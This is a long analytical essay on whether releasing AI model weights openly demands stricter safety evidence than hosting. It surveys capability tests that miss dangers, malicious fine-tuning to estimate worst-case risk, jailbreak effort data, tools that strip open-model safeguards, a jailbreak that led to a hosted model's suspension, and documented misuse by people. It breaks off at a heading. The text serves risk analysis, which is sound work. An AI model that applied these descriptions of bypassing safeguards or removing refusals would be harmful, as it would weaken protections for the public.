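# Objections to the irreversibility argument for stricter evidence before open release of AI models

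## The argument for stricter evidence before open release

According to the irreversibility argument, an artificial intelligence developer needs stricter evidence of safety before publishing a model for anyone to download than before offering the same model as an online service, because nobody can undo the publication. Company executives, academic researchers and policy institutes have made versions of this argument, many since 2025, as freely downloadable models have come close to the best commercial ones.

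The argument concerns a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Some developers publish the weights, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Others offer a hosted model, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting people use the model through an app or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests and receives answers. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper, saying that some companies control every dealing a customer has with the helper, while others offer one that "you just get to take home".

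Open weights provide less than full open source. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, many developers who describe their models as open withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This makes little difference to the present argument, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and change its behaviour.

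### What a clean test leaves open

Before release, the larger developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. A missed capability, or false negative, is one that the model has but the tests did not find.

Tests can miss a model's abilities because failing a task is weaker evidence than completing it. A model that completes a task can do it, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools, more attempts or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that testers can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Its best example comes from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set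 of buffer overflows, a common class of memory error in software. Researchers on another project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. These were benchmark exercises, not attacks on live systems, so they show how far a score can move but give little evidence of how much harm a low score might conceal.

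*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions whenever a user asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after release. This flaw is closer to a gap in a safeguard than to a hidden capability, but testers can miss either one. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic wrote of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

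Testers can also err in the other direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk, because they mostly assess single tools, while real projects would combine several. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a dangerous capability is present but does not reduce it to zero. The dispute is over how low that probability has to be for open release.

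### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Testers sometimes miss a dangerous capability.
2. The provider of a hosted model can patch it, monitor its use or withdraw it.
3. The publisher of open weights can do none of these things to copies that others already hold.
4. A missed capability therefore costs more under open release than under hosting.
5. The costlier an error would be, the stronger the evidence a developer should have before risking it.

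It follows that a developer should have stronger evidence that dangerous capabilities are absent before publishing weights than before hosting the model.

Two OpenAI releases illustrate premises 2 and 3. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares this case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have replaced its own published copy with a corrected one, but it could not have changed the copies on other people's machines. A host can fix a model for every user at once, whereas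 corrected open weights help only where people choose to install them, and someone who wants the model for its dangerous capability has good reason to keep the old version.

The publisher of an open-weight model also cannot monitor its users as a company that hosts its own model can. CBS News reported in October 2026 on Anthropic's disclosure that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees, the company could see the misuse, ban and report the accounts, and use what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

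The key factor in both examples is exposure time, the period during which people who would misuse a dangerous model can use it. If the model is hosted, exposure ends when the provider notices the problem and acts. After an open release, it ends only when the model is no longer worth misusing, perhaps because something better has replaced it or society has built defences against it.

Barnett and Thiergart give another reason for caution, which bears on premise 1. They argue that testing for misuse works only if testers are better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do. Testers often have an advantage with a hosted model, because they can study versions without safety training or fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to bring out dangerous skills. Attackers who hold the weights can do the same. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an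 open-weight model than for a hosted one, regardless of how much harm a missed danger could do.

The irreversibility argument concerns capabilities that developers do not know about. It is easily confused with a similar argument about capabilities they do know about. A provider that knows its hosted model can assist with weapons may still offer it behind filters, refusals and identity checks, but users of open weights can disable the filters and train away the refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. This supports publishing only less capable models, whereas the irreversibility argument supports investigating more thoroughly before concluding that a model is one of them.

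Four common objections to the argument target different premises. Critics of premise 2 reply that providers have less control over hosted models than it assumes. Users defeat safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Intruders may commit weight theft, the unauthorised copying of a withheld model's parameters. Competitors can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Critics of premise 4 object that rivals soon replicate whatever a developer withholds. If people who would misuse a model can turn to a substitute, another model or source with about the same capability, then open release adds little to the harm they could already do. On this view, only that added harm, called the marginal risk, should count.

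The remaining two objections are to premise 5, because it weighs only one kind of error, and not to the claimed harm of a miss. The first is that openness also has lasting benefits, so a developer may face opposing irreversibilities, meaning lasting losses both from releasing and from waiting. The second is that long withholding may produce entrenchment, an advantage for those who hold the most capable models that grows harder to undo the longer it lasts. None of the four objections contradicts the claims that testers miss things and that published weights cannot be recalled.

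### The rule and an invented example

Decision theory makes premise 5 exact. Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, L the loss if the model turns out to have a dangerous capability, and p the probability that it has one although testers found none. Release brings B in any case and causes L with probability p, so its expected value is B − pL. Release is therefore worth it only when p is below B/L, the tolerated probability of a missed capability. A lower tolerated probability is a stricter standard of evidence.

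This example is invented, and its units are arbitrary. A model brings a benefit of 0.1 units a month for 60 months, so B = 6. If it has a dangerous capability that testers missed, it does 10 units of harm a month while the wrong people can use it. If the model is hosted, the provider notices and stops the harm after 2 months, but if the weights are open, the harm continues for all 60.

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
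|---|---|---|
| Benefit, B | 6 | 6 |
| Exposure time | 2 months | 60 months |
| Loss if the capability is there, L | 20 | 600 |
| Tolerated probability, B/L | 30% | 1% |

The developer may host the model even when there is nearly a one in three chance that testers have missed something, but it may publish the weights only if that chance is below one in a hundred, which is about thirty times lower.

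The factor of thirty comes entirely from the exposure times, 60 months against 2. The size of the benefit and the severity of the harm affect how strict each standard is, but not the ratio between them. If the harm were 100 units a month, the tolerated probabilities would be 3% for hosting and 0.1% for open release. If it were 1 unit a month, the figure for open release would rise to 10% and the figure for hosting to 300%, so hosting would be worthwhile even if the developer were certain the model had the capability. Anyone who accepts the set-up and wants to narrow the gap between the standards has to show that the exposure times are closer together than 60 and 2 months, or that benefits or monthly harms differ between the two forms of release.

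How accurate a test must be to meet the lower figure depends on how likely testers already thought the model was to be dangerous. Suppose 100 of 200 models are dangerous and a test never raises a false alarm. If the test misses 43 of the dangerous models, 143 models pass and 30% of those are dangerous, which is just low enough for hosting. For open release the test may miss only one, so that about 1% of the 101 models that pass are dangerous. A developer cannot get from 43 misses to one by repeating the same test, because a method that overlooks a capability once will tend to overlook it again. The developer needs different and more searching methods, and if Barnett and Thiergart are right that testing cannot put an upper limit on a model's capabilities, it may never be able to demonstrate a miss rate that low.

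The arithmetic makes three simplifications. First, it assumes that the provider of the hosted model repairs it and that the benefits continue. If the provider has to withdraw the model instead, the benefits also stop after two months, and the tolerated probability for hosting drops from 30% to about 23%. Second, the example gives both forms of release the same benefit. This isolates the effect of exposure time but leaves no reason to publish weights when hosting is possible, and the case for open release rests on benefits that hosting cannot supply. Third, the rule treats release as a one-time choice. A developer that hosts a model can publish the weights later, but one that has published them cannot take them back, and under the economic theory of irreversible choices the option to wait has a value of its own.

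### Who makes the argument, and in what form

Developers of both open and closed models have supported premise 3, the factual part of the argument. On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's first open-weight language model in years, which had been due that month, to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, 2025), meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model as it retires hosted ones. OpenAI thus sought more evidence because it could not reverse the release. Altman was not opposed to openness at the time. Earlier that year, according to Fortune (2025), he had conceded that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed.

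Several groups have since turned the point into a recommendation. Özcan and colleagues, who write that open weights come with "no undo button", want developers to open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Zhang argues that irreversibility calls for better work before release, in particular an explicit description of the attackers that testers have in mind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research needs, cites the fact that risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once weights are out as a reason to treat misuse as a shared international interest.

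*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. It is a joint document of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues observe that a developer can release a hosted model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are released. They conclude that developers should set the results that trigger further scrutiny more conservatively for open-weight models, and may also need lower capability thresholds. They also want testers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it after fine-tuning, rather than by its behaviour as released.

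Z.AI's involvement makes the argument more credible, because a company whose business depends on publishing weights gains nothing from exaggerating their danger. Tse and colleagues also limit the stricter standard. It applies in full to models that exceed the best hosted ones, while releases well below the frontier need only light measures.

They also describe a middle course, staged release. For its model GLM-5.3, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The first step is an example of defender-first access, in which selected defenders get a model before its wider release. In terms of the example, a staged release lets the developer use the two-month exposure to look for capabilities that testers missed before accepting the sixty-month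 exposure. How much it can reveal depends on whether early users try what later attackers will try.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the most prominent advocate of the argument's premises, but his conclusion is milder than his critics often suppose. He set it out in a post published by Anthropic in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and because released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He nevertheless rejected a ban, arguing that it would do nothing about misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for mandatory safety testing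 of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wrote that whether open models pose an increased risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

That last step fits poorly with the argument. Tests can show what a model is able to do and how easily someone can strip out its safeguards. Everyone knows before testing starts that published weights can't be recalled, and this affects how reassuring a given result should be. A single test for all models could have one pass mark for hosting and another for publication, but Amodei's post leaves open where those marks should be.

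Critics also accuse Anthropic of disparaging open weights to protect its own business from cheaper competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. It is reasonable to suspect Amodei's motives, but this doesn't affect the premises of his argument. The more than 70 companies that signed an open letter in defence of open weights that month also acknowledged "real and distinct risks".

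### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

OpenAI went ahead with the release Altman had postponed on 5 August 2025, publishing the models as gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The tests it ran beforehand are the most fully documented attempt by a developer to meet a higher standard of evidence for open weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company did the extra work because determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm after release, and OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

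In the ordinary tests, the larger model as released fell below the level that OpenAI's internal risk policy labels High. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could raise the model to High by further training, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open models.

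To answer the question about attackers, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI simulated one in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an adversary with technical skill, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them and still performed well on general benchmarks. For biology, they continued the training with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system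 to retrieve a hidden string of text.

In biology the training made a large difference on some measures. On one set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability. The fine-tuned model still scored below experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues report that it scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below o3 on all their other biology benchmarks. In the model card, which covers a slightly later version, o3 scores higher on the tacit knowledge test too. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found the fine-tuned model about level with o3 on average across four further evaluations. These comparisons matter because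 OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

The cybersecurity training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it three percentage points behind o3. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of five simulated network intrusions unaided. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter one trying to avoid detection on a live system.

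OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all open-weight models from Chinese developers. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned these competitors, so their scores understated what an attacker could get from them, and gpt-oss's true lead was probably smaller than the measured one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either domain even after this training, and the company released it.

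Outside experts also reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. One result was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting built from procedures that scientists had never published online.

This was stricter evidence in one sense, though the contrast with hosted models is one of degree. OpenAI had also tested two hosted models in similar ways, removing refusals from ChatGPT agent in the same way and running benchmarks on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and still released it, with safeguards. Its practice for open weights differed most clearly in how it used the results. The finding that attackers could not reach High contributed to the decision to release, and if that finding was wrong, OpenAI would have had no safeguards of its own to fall back on.

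OpenAI reported that the model did not reach the threshold but gave no probability, so it is hard to say how low the tests brought the chance of a miss. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why they may have underestimated the model: their training sets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They may also have underestimated it because they simulated an attacker with the methods of summer 2025, and every copy downloaded that August will still work when attackers have better methods. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% when only its scaffolding changed.

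Wallace and colleagues also warn that if each developer asks only whether its release goes much beyond what is already public, a series of releases could bring open models to High or beyond without any single step looking large. They advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

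## Jailbreaks and the claim that hosted models can be withdrawn

Critics of premise 2 doubt that providers can patch, monitor and withdraw hosted models as reliably as it assumes. How far they are right depends on which of three powers "reversible" refers to. A provider may be able to stop all future access to the model, repair its safeguards so that people can keep using it without getting dangerous help, or undo past harm and take back knowledge the model has already passed on.

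A provider can stop future access to a hosted model, because the model runs only on the provider's servers. The provider can only partly repair the model's safeguards, since users can find other jailbreaks after one is blocked. It also cannot undo harm. For example, banning someone who used a model to steal a database does not return the data. A publisher can neither stop the use of downloaded weights nor repair their safeguards, so hosting is still the more reversible form of release. The remaining question is whether the difference is close to the example's 2 months against 60.

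Critics can describe a plausible case in which the power to withdraw a hosted model is of little use. Suppose the model has a dangerous capability that testers missed. Some users reach it with jailbreaks, and others only need to ask, because nobody thought to guard against it. They hide who they are, so the provider learns of the misuse late or never. When it does ban an account, the user opens another. Malicious users then have access to the model for most of the time it is offered, because the provider doesn't know it has a reason to withdraw it.

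### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also found that some safeguards were becoming much harder to break. For certain kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although the testers still broke all of them. Davies attributed the increase to the work developers put into safeguards. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and capability scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

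Resistance to jailbreaks also varied within a single model, which took Davies's team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Developers put their strongest safeguards where they expect danger, so the 10-minute figure may be the better guide to how well a hosted model resists misuse of a capability that testers overlooked. Users need no jailbreak if the model has no relevant safeguard.

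By the summer of 2026 the best hosted models were harder to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. The researchers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but every attack they ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. For those two models, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help, below an estimated $14,000.

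That sum would deter a casual user, but it is much less than the millions of dollars in computing that OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend in its gpt-oss tests. An attacker with that much money could probably afford to break the safeguards of a hosted model. However, a provider that discovers the jailbreak can block it and make the attacker start again. There is less public evidence about how quickly providers do this than about how quickly testers break the safeguards, and the fullest record comes from a single case in June 2026.

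### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work in computer security. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with what it described as the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look harmful. As a margin for error, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

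Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had also spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government within three days of the release.

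On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer's access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

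The company then trained a new classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and says it does so in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order.

Critics of premise 2 can point out that outside researchers got past Anthropic's safeguards within days, even though the company was well funded and had official help. Anthropic itself wrote that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" and that it expected people to find universal jailbreaks eventually. The 99% figure for its repair applies to only one technique, and the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are,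 which allows for cases where a jailbreak exploits some basic ability of the model and a patch would take a long time.

The case also shows that a developer can stop future access to a hosted model. Anthropic shut off a model it had made available to hundreds of millions of people, which cut off everyone who had been using the bypass, whether or not Anthropic could identify them. If it had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June could have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but not the use of copies already made.

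The shutdown was also reversible. Anthropic thought it unnecessary. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reprinted the company's full statement, which argued that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the finding minor. But if it was right, customers lost less than three weeks of access to a false alarm, or about 0.06 of the 6 units of benefit in the invented example. A host can reasonably act on weak evidence because it can restore the model if the evidence turns out to be wrong, whereas a publisher of open weights has to be right before release because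 it cannot withdraw them afterward.

The episode is less informative about how long a provider takes to notice misuse, because skilled researchers were looking for a way past the safeguards at a time of unusual attention, and the result reached the authorities. Anthropic already knew that the model was good at finding vulnerabilities and had built the classifiers for that reason, so the episode did not involve a missed capability. The government ended the exposure, over Anthropic's objection. A provider that can withdraw a model may not choose to, and the government's power to force a withdrawal raises a separate worry about who controls access.

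### Misuse that Anthropic found

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure about the misuse of Claude provides better evidence about noticing misuse. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) highlighted a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign and attempts by Chinese companies to copy Claude's abilities. The full disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For some of these operations, it describes how long the misuse lasted and what happened after the ban.

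In one case a ban held only briefly. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries it does not serve. It banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the platform's relay networks. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention, meaning nobody keeps the content of the exchanges. Anthropic was still banning linked accounts when it published its findings.

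Stolen credentials also gave attackers weeks of access. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one company's stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic, for about three weeks. A lone hacktivist ran a campaign against European political parties and media for a month entirely on stolen keys. The attackers did not break into Anthropic's systems or obtain the model's weights in either case. Many of the attacks Anthropic describes were much faster. One group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Stopping access after three weeks does not help the first victims of an attack that takes hours, though it may protect later ones.

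Some tools people built with Claude kept working after the bans. One customer, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, used it to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local computers with other AI models, and Anthropic acknowledged that banning the account did not affect it. A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic has evidence that, before the ban, the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

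However, the Yemen case is also evidence that withdrawing access can limit harm. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours went back to Claude to find out why. It still needed help, so losing access would have hindered it. With an open-weight model, it could have kept getting help after further failed tests. Much of the misuse in the disclosure also involved continued use. One researcher working on avian influenza, for example, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Long projects run into new problems, so a provider can do some good by cutting off access partway, even though it can't take back earlier answers.

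Several safeguards worked better than critics might expect. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked high-risk biology, which left the influenza researcher with two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged their help to be limited. It also stopped several propaganda operations before they found an audience, including one that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites. It found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of unauthorised copying of a model's abilities.

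None of this shows how much misuse Anthropic missed. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows what share of the offenders that was. The September disclosure gives durations only for cases that were eventually discovered, and undiscovered cases probably lasted longer. The problem is worst for capabilities that developers have not anticipated. Two researchers used Claude in projects on venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons, and the biological classifier hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. The company concluded that a classifier alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones in such areas, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to verified users.

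Providers can improve their monitoring, but some of the burden falls on their customers. Anthropic required all customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study and block jailbreaks, and said that this did real harm to its relations with them. A provider that promises not to keep records loses much of its ability to notice a missed capability. Premise 2 therefore needs to be qualified, because although providers can monitor hosted models, some have agreed not to look at part of the traffic.

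### What happens to safeguards on open weights

Removing the safeguards from open weights takes less effort than jailbreaking the best hosted models, and it has to be done only once. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists reported that they had used a freely available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under 10 minutes, without specialist hardware (also published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The tool's creator said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

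The gap in effort varies with the model. Davies reported in late 2025 that open-weight models were on average 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but that some hosted models could still be compromised in about 10 minutes, at least as quickly as the open-weight Llama 3.3. More recent tests suggest that safeguards are very hard to preserve in open models. Researchers at Waterloo and FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

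A larger difference appears after the safeguards have failed. A jailbreak for a hosted model has to work every time someone uses it, and the provider may be watching the system and can change it overnight. The more widely people share a jailbreak, the more likely the provider is to hear of it. Anthropic now has a team that monitors reports of jailbreaks around the clock and a programme through which outside researchers can submit them.

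With open weights, sharing has the opposite effect. One competent person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which others can then download and use without any skill. The toolmaker told the Financial Times that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and a download is not in itself misuse, since many people remove refusals because they find them annoying. The spread of these copies still shows how little a publisher can do to contain a change once someone has made it. An altered copy works offline, leaves the developer no record to inspect and keeps working when the developer improves the next version.

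The Financial Times noted that this way of removing safeguards is hard to apply to models such as Claude or ChatGPT, because outsiders cannot access their internals. That advantage would end if the weights were stolen or leaked.

### How far the objection moves the numbers

In the invented example, the tolerated probability for hosting is 30% because the provider stops the misuse after 2 months. If stopping it took 6 months, which is plausible for a determined group given the virology platform's repeated returns, the loss at 10 units of harm a month would rise from 20 to 60 and the tolerated probability would fall to 10%. That standard is three times as strict, but still ten times looser than the 1% for open release.

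Misuse that the provider never finds has a larger effect than a slow response. Suppose the provider stops most misuse after 2 months, but a tenth of the harm continues until month 60 because some users escape detection or tools they have built keep working. The first 2 months cause 20 units of harm and the remaining 58 cause 1 unit each, for a total of 78. The tolerated probability drops to about 8%, lower than if the provider had taken 6 months to stop all misuse.

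| | Loss if the capability is there, L | Tolerated probability, B/L |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, all harm stops after 2 months | 20 | 30% |
| Hosted, all harm stops after 6 months | 60 | 10% |
| Hosted, a tenth of the harm continues to month 60 | 78 | about 8% |
| Hosted, half of the harm continues to month 60 | 310 | about 2% |
| Hosted, the harm never stops | 600 | 1% |
| Open weights | 600 | 1% |

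The critic can equate hosted models with open weights only by assuming that the provider stops none of the misuse over the model's full 60 months. The evidence doesn't support that assumption. Anthropic's bans were often late and sometimes incomplete, but they ended some operations outright, and its classifiers confined one dangerous project to weaker models. In June, within a day of the government's order, it took the most drastic step available.

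The example also treats a month of harm as equally bad whether the model is hosted or its weights are open. That may be about right for a capability that nobody has thought to guard. Once the provider knows of the capability, safeguards that stop even some of the attempts reduce the harm done each month as well as how long it lasts, so the tolerated probability for hosting rises again. With open weights, anyone who wanted to remove the same safeguards could do so within minutes.

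Parity is more plausible if the harm does not build up steadily. If someone could get everything needed for a catastrophe from a few conversations in the first week, cutting off access in the second month would achieve almost nothing, and the loss under hosting would approach the loss under open release. Whether any real capability works like this depends on the particular danger. Anthropic found long biological and weapons projects that needed repeated help, while a single stolen database may do all its damage at once. Hosting still limits how many people get that far, whereas open weights keep reaching new users for years.

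Even where the objection succeeds, it doesn't strengthen the case for open release. Every row of the table that favours the critic lowers the figure for hosted models towards 1% and leaves the figure for open weights unchanged. If providers rarely catch misuse in time, that supports demanding stricter evidence before hosting a model, but so far it doesn't justify accepting weaker evidence before releasing the weights.

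## Stolen weights and capabilities copied through hosted access

A provider can withdraw a hosted model only while it controls every copy. Someone may steal the weights, a partner may leak them, or a competitor may train its own model on the hosted model's answers and publish the result. The provider cannot reverse any of these. Critics of premise 2 conclude that hosting only lowers the chance that a release becomes irreversible.

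How much the risk of theft or copying weakens the case for a looser standard under hosting depends on how likely either is, whether the exact weights or only an imitation gets out, and whether one actor or everyone gains access.

### Which attackers developers can keep out

The best-known scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts for it, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five categories by resources and skill. The lowest covers amateurs, the third includes criminal hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees, and the fifth covers the rare operations in which a state assigns a dedicated team to one target. The report also lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins, and assesses, with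 the experts' help, how feasible each is for each category.

The five security levels are based on those scores. Each level is the protection a company needs against the attacker category of the same number. A defence is first included at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible for the first three categories but feasible for the fourth or fifth, so a company that has reached only Level 3 may have no defence against them.

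The scores rate single steps in a break-in at an average technology company with basic security, so a developer cannot use them as the likelihood of a theft. The experts also agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted security measures meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers. Its protections had similar limits in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. They cover cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine software flaws nobody else has discovered. Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard that would cover them.

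Anthropic's admission about its own security is credible, since a company gains little from advertising a weakness. Its judgement of competitors is less reliable, because it cannot inspect their security. Anthropic also falls short of its own advice. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and cites RAND's Security Level 4.

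Anthropic's controls include limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The bandwidth limits make sense because a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. Outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work, since the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten it listed. It expects protecting the weights to get harder because its models run in a growing number of data centres with uneven security, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Closing off other ways of extracting a model's abilities also makes stealing the weights more attractive.

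### Leaks and thefts so far

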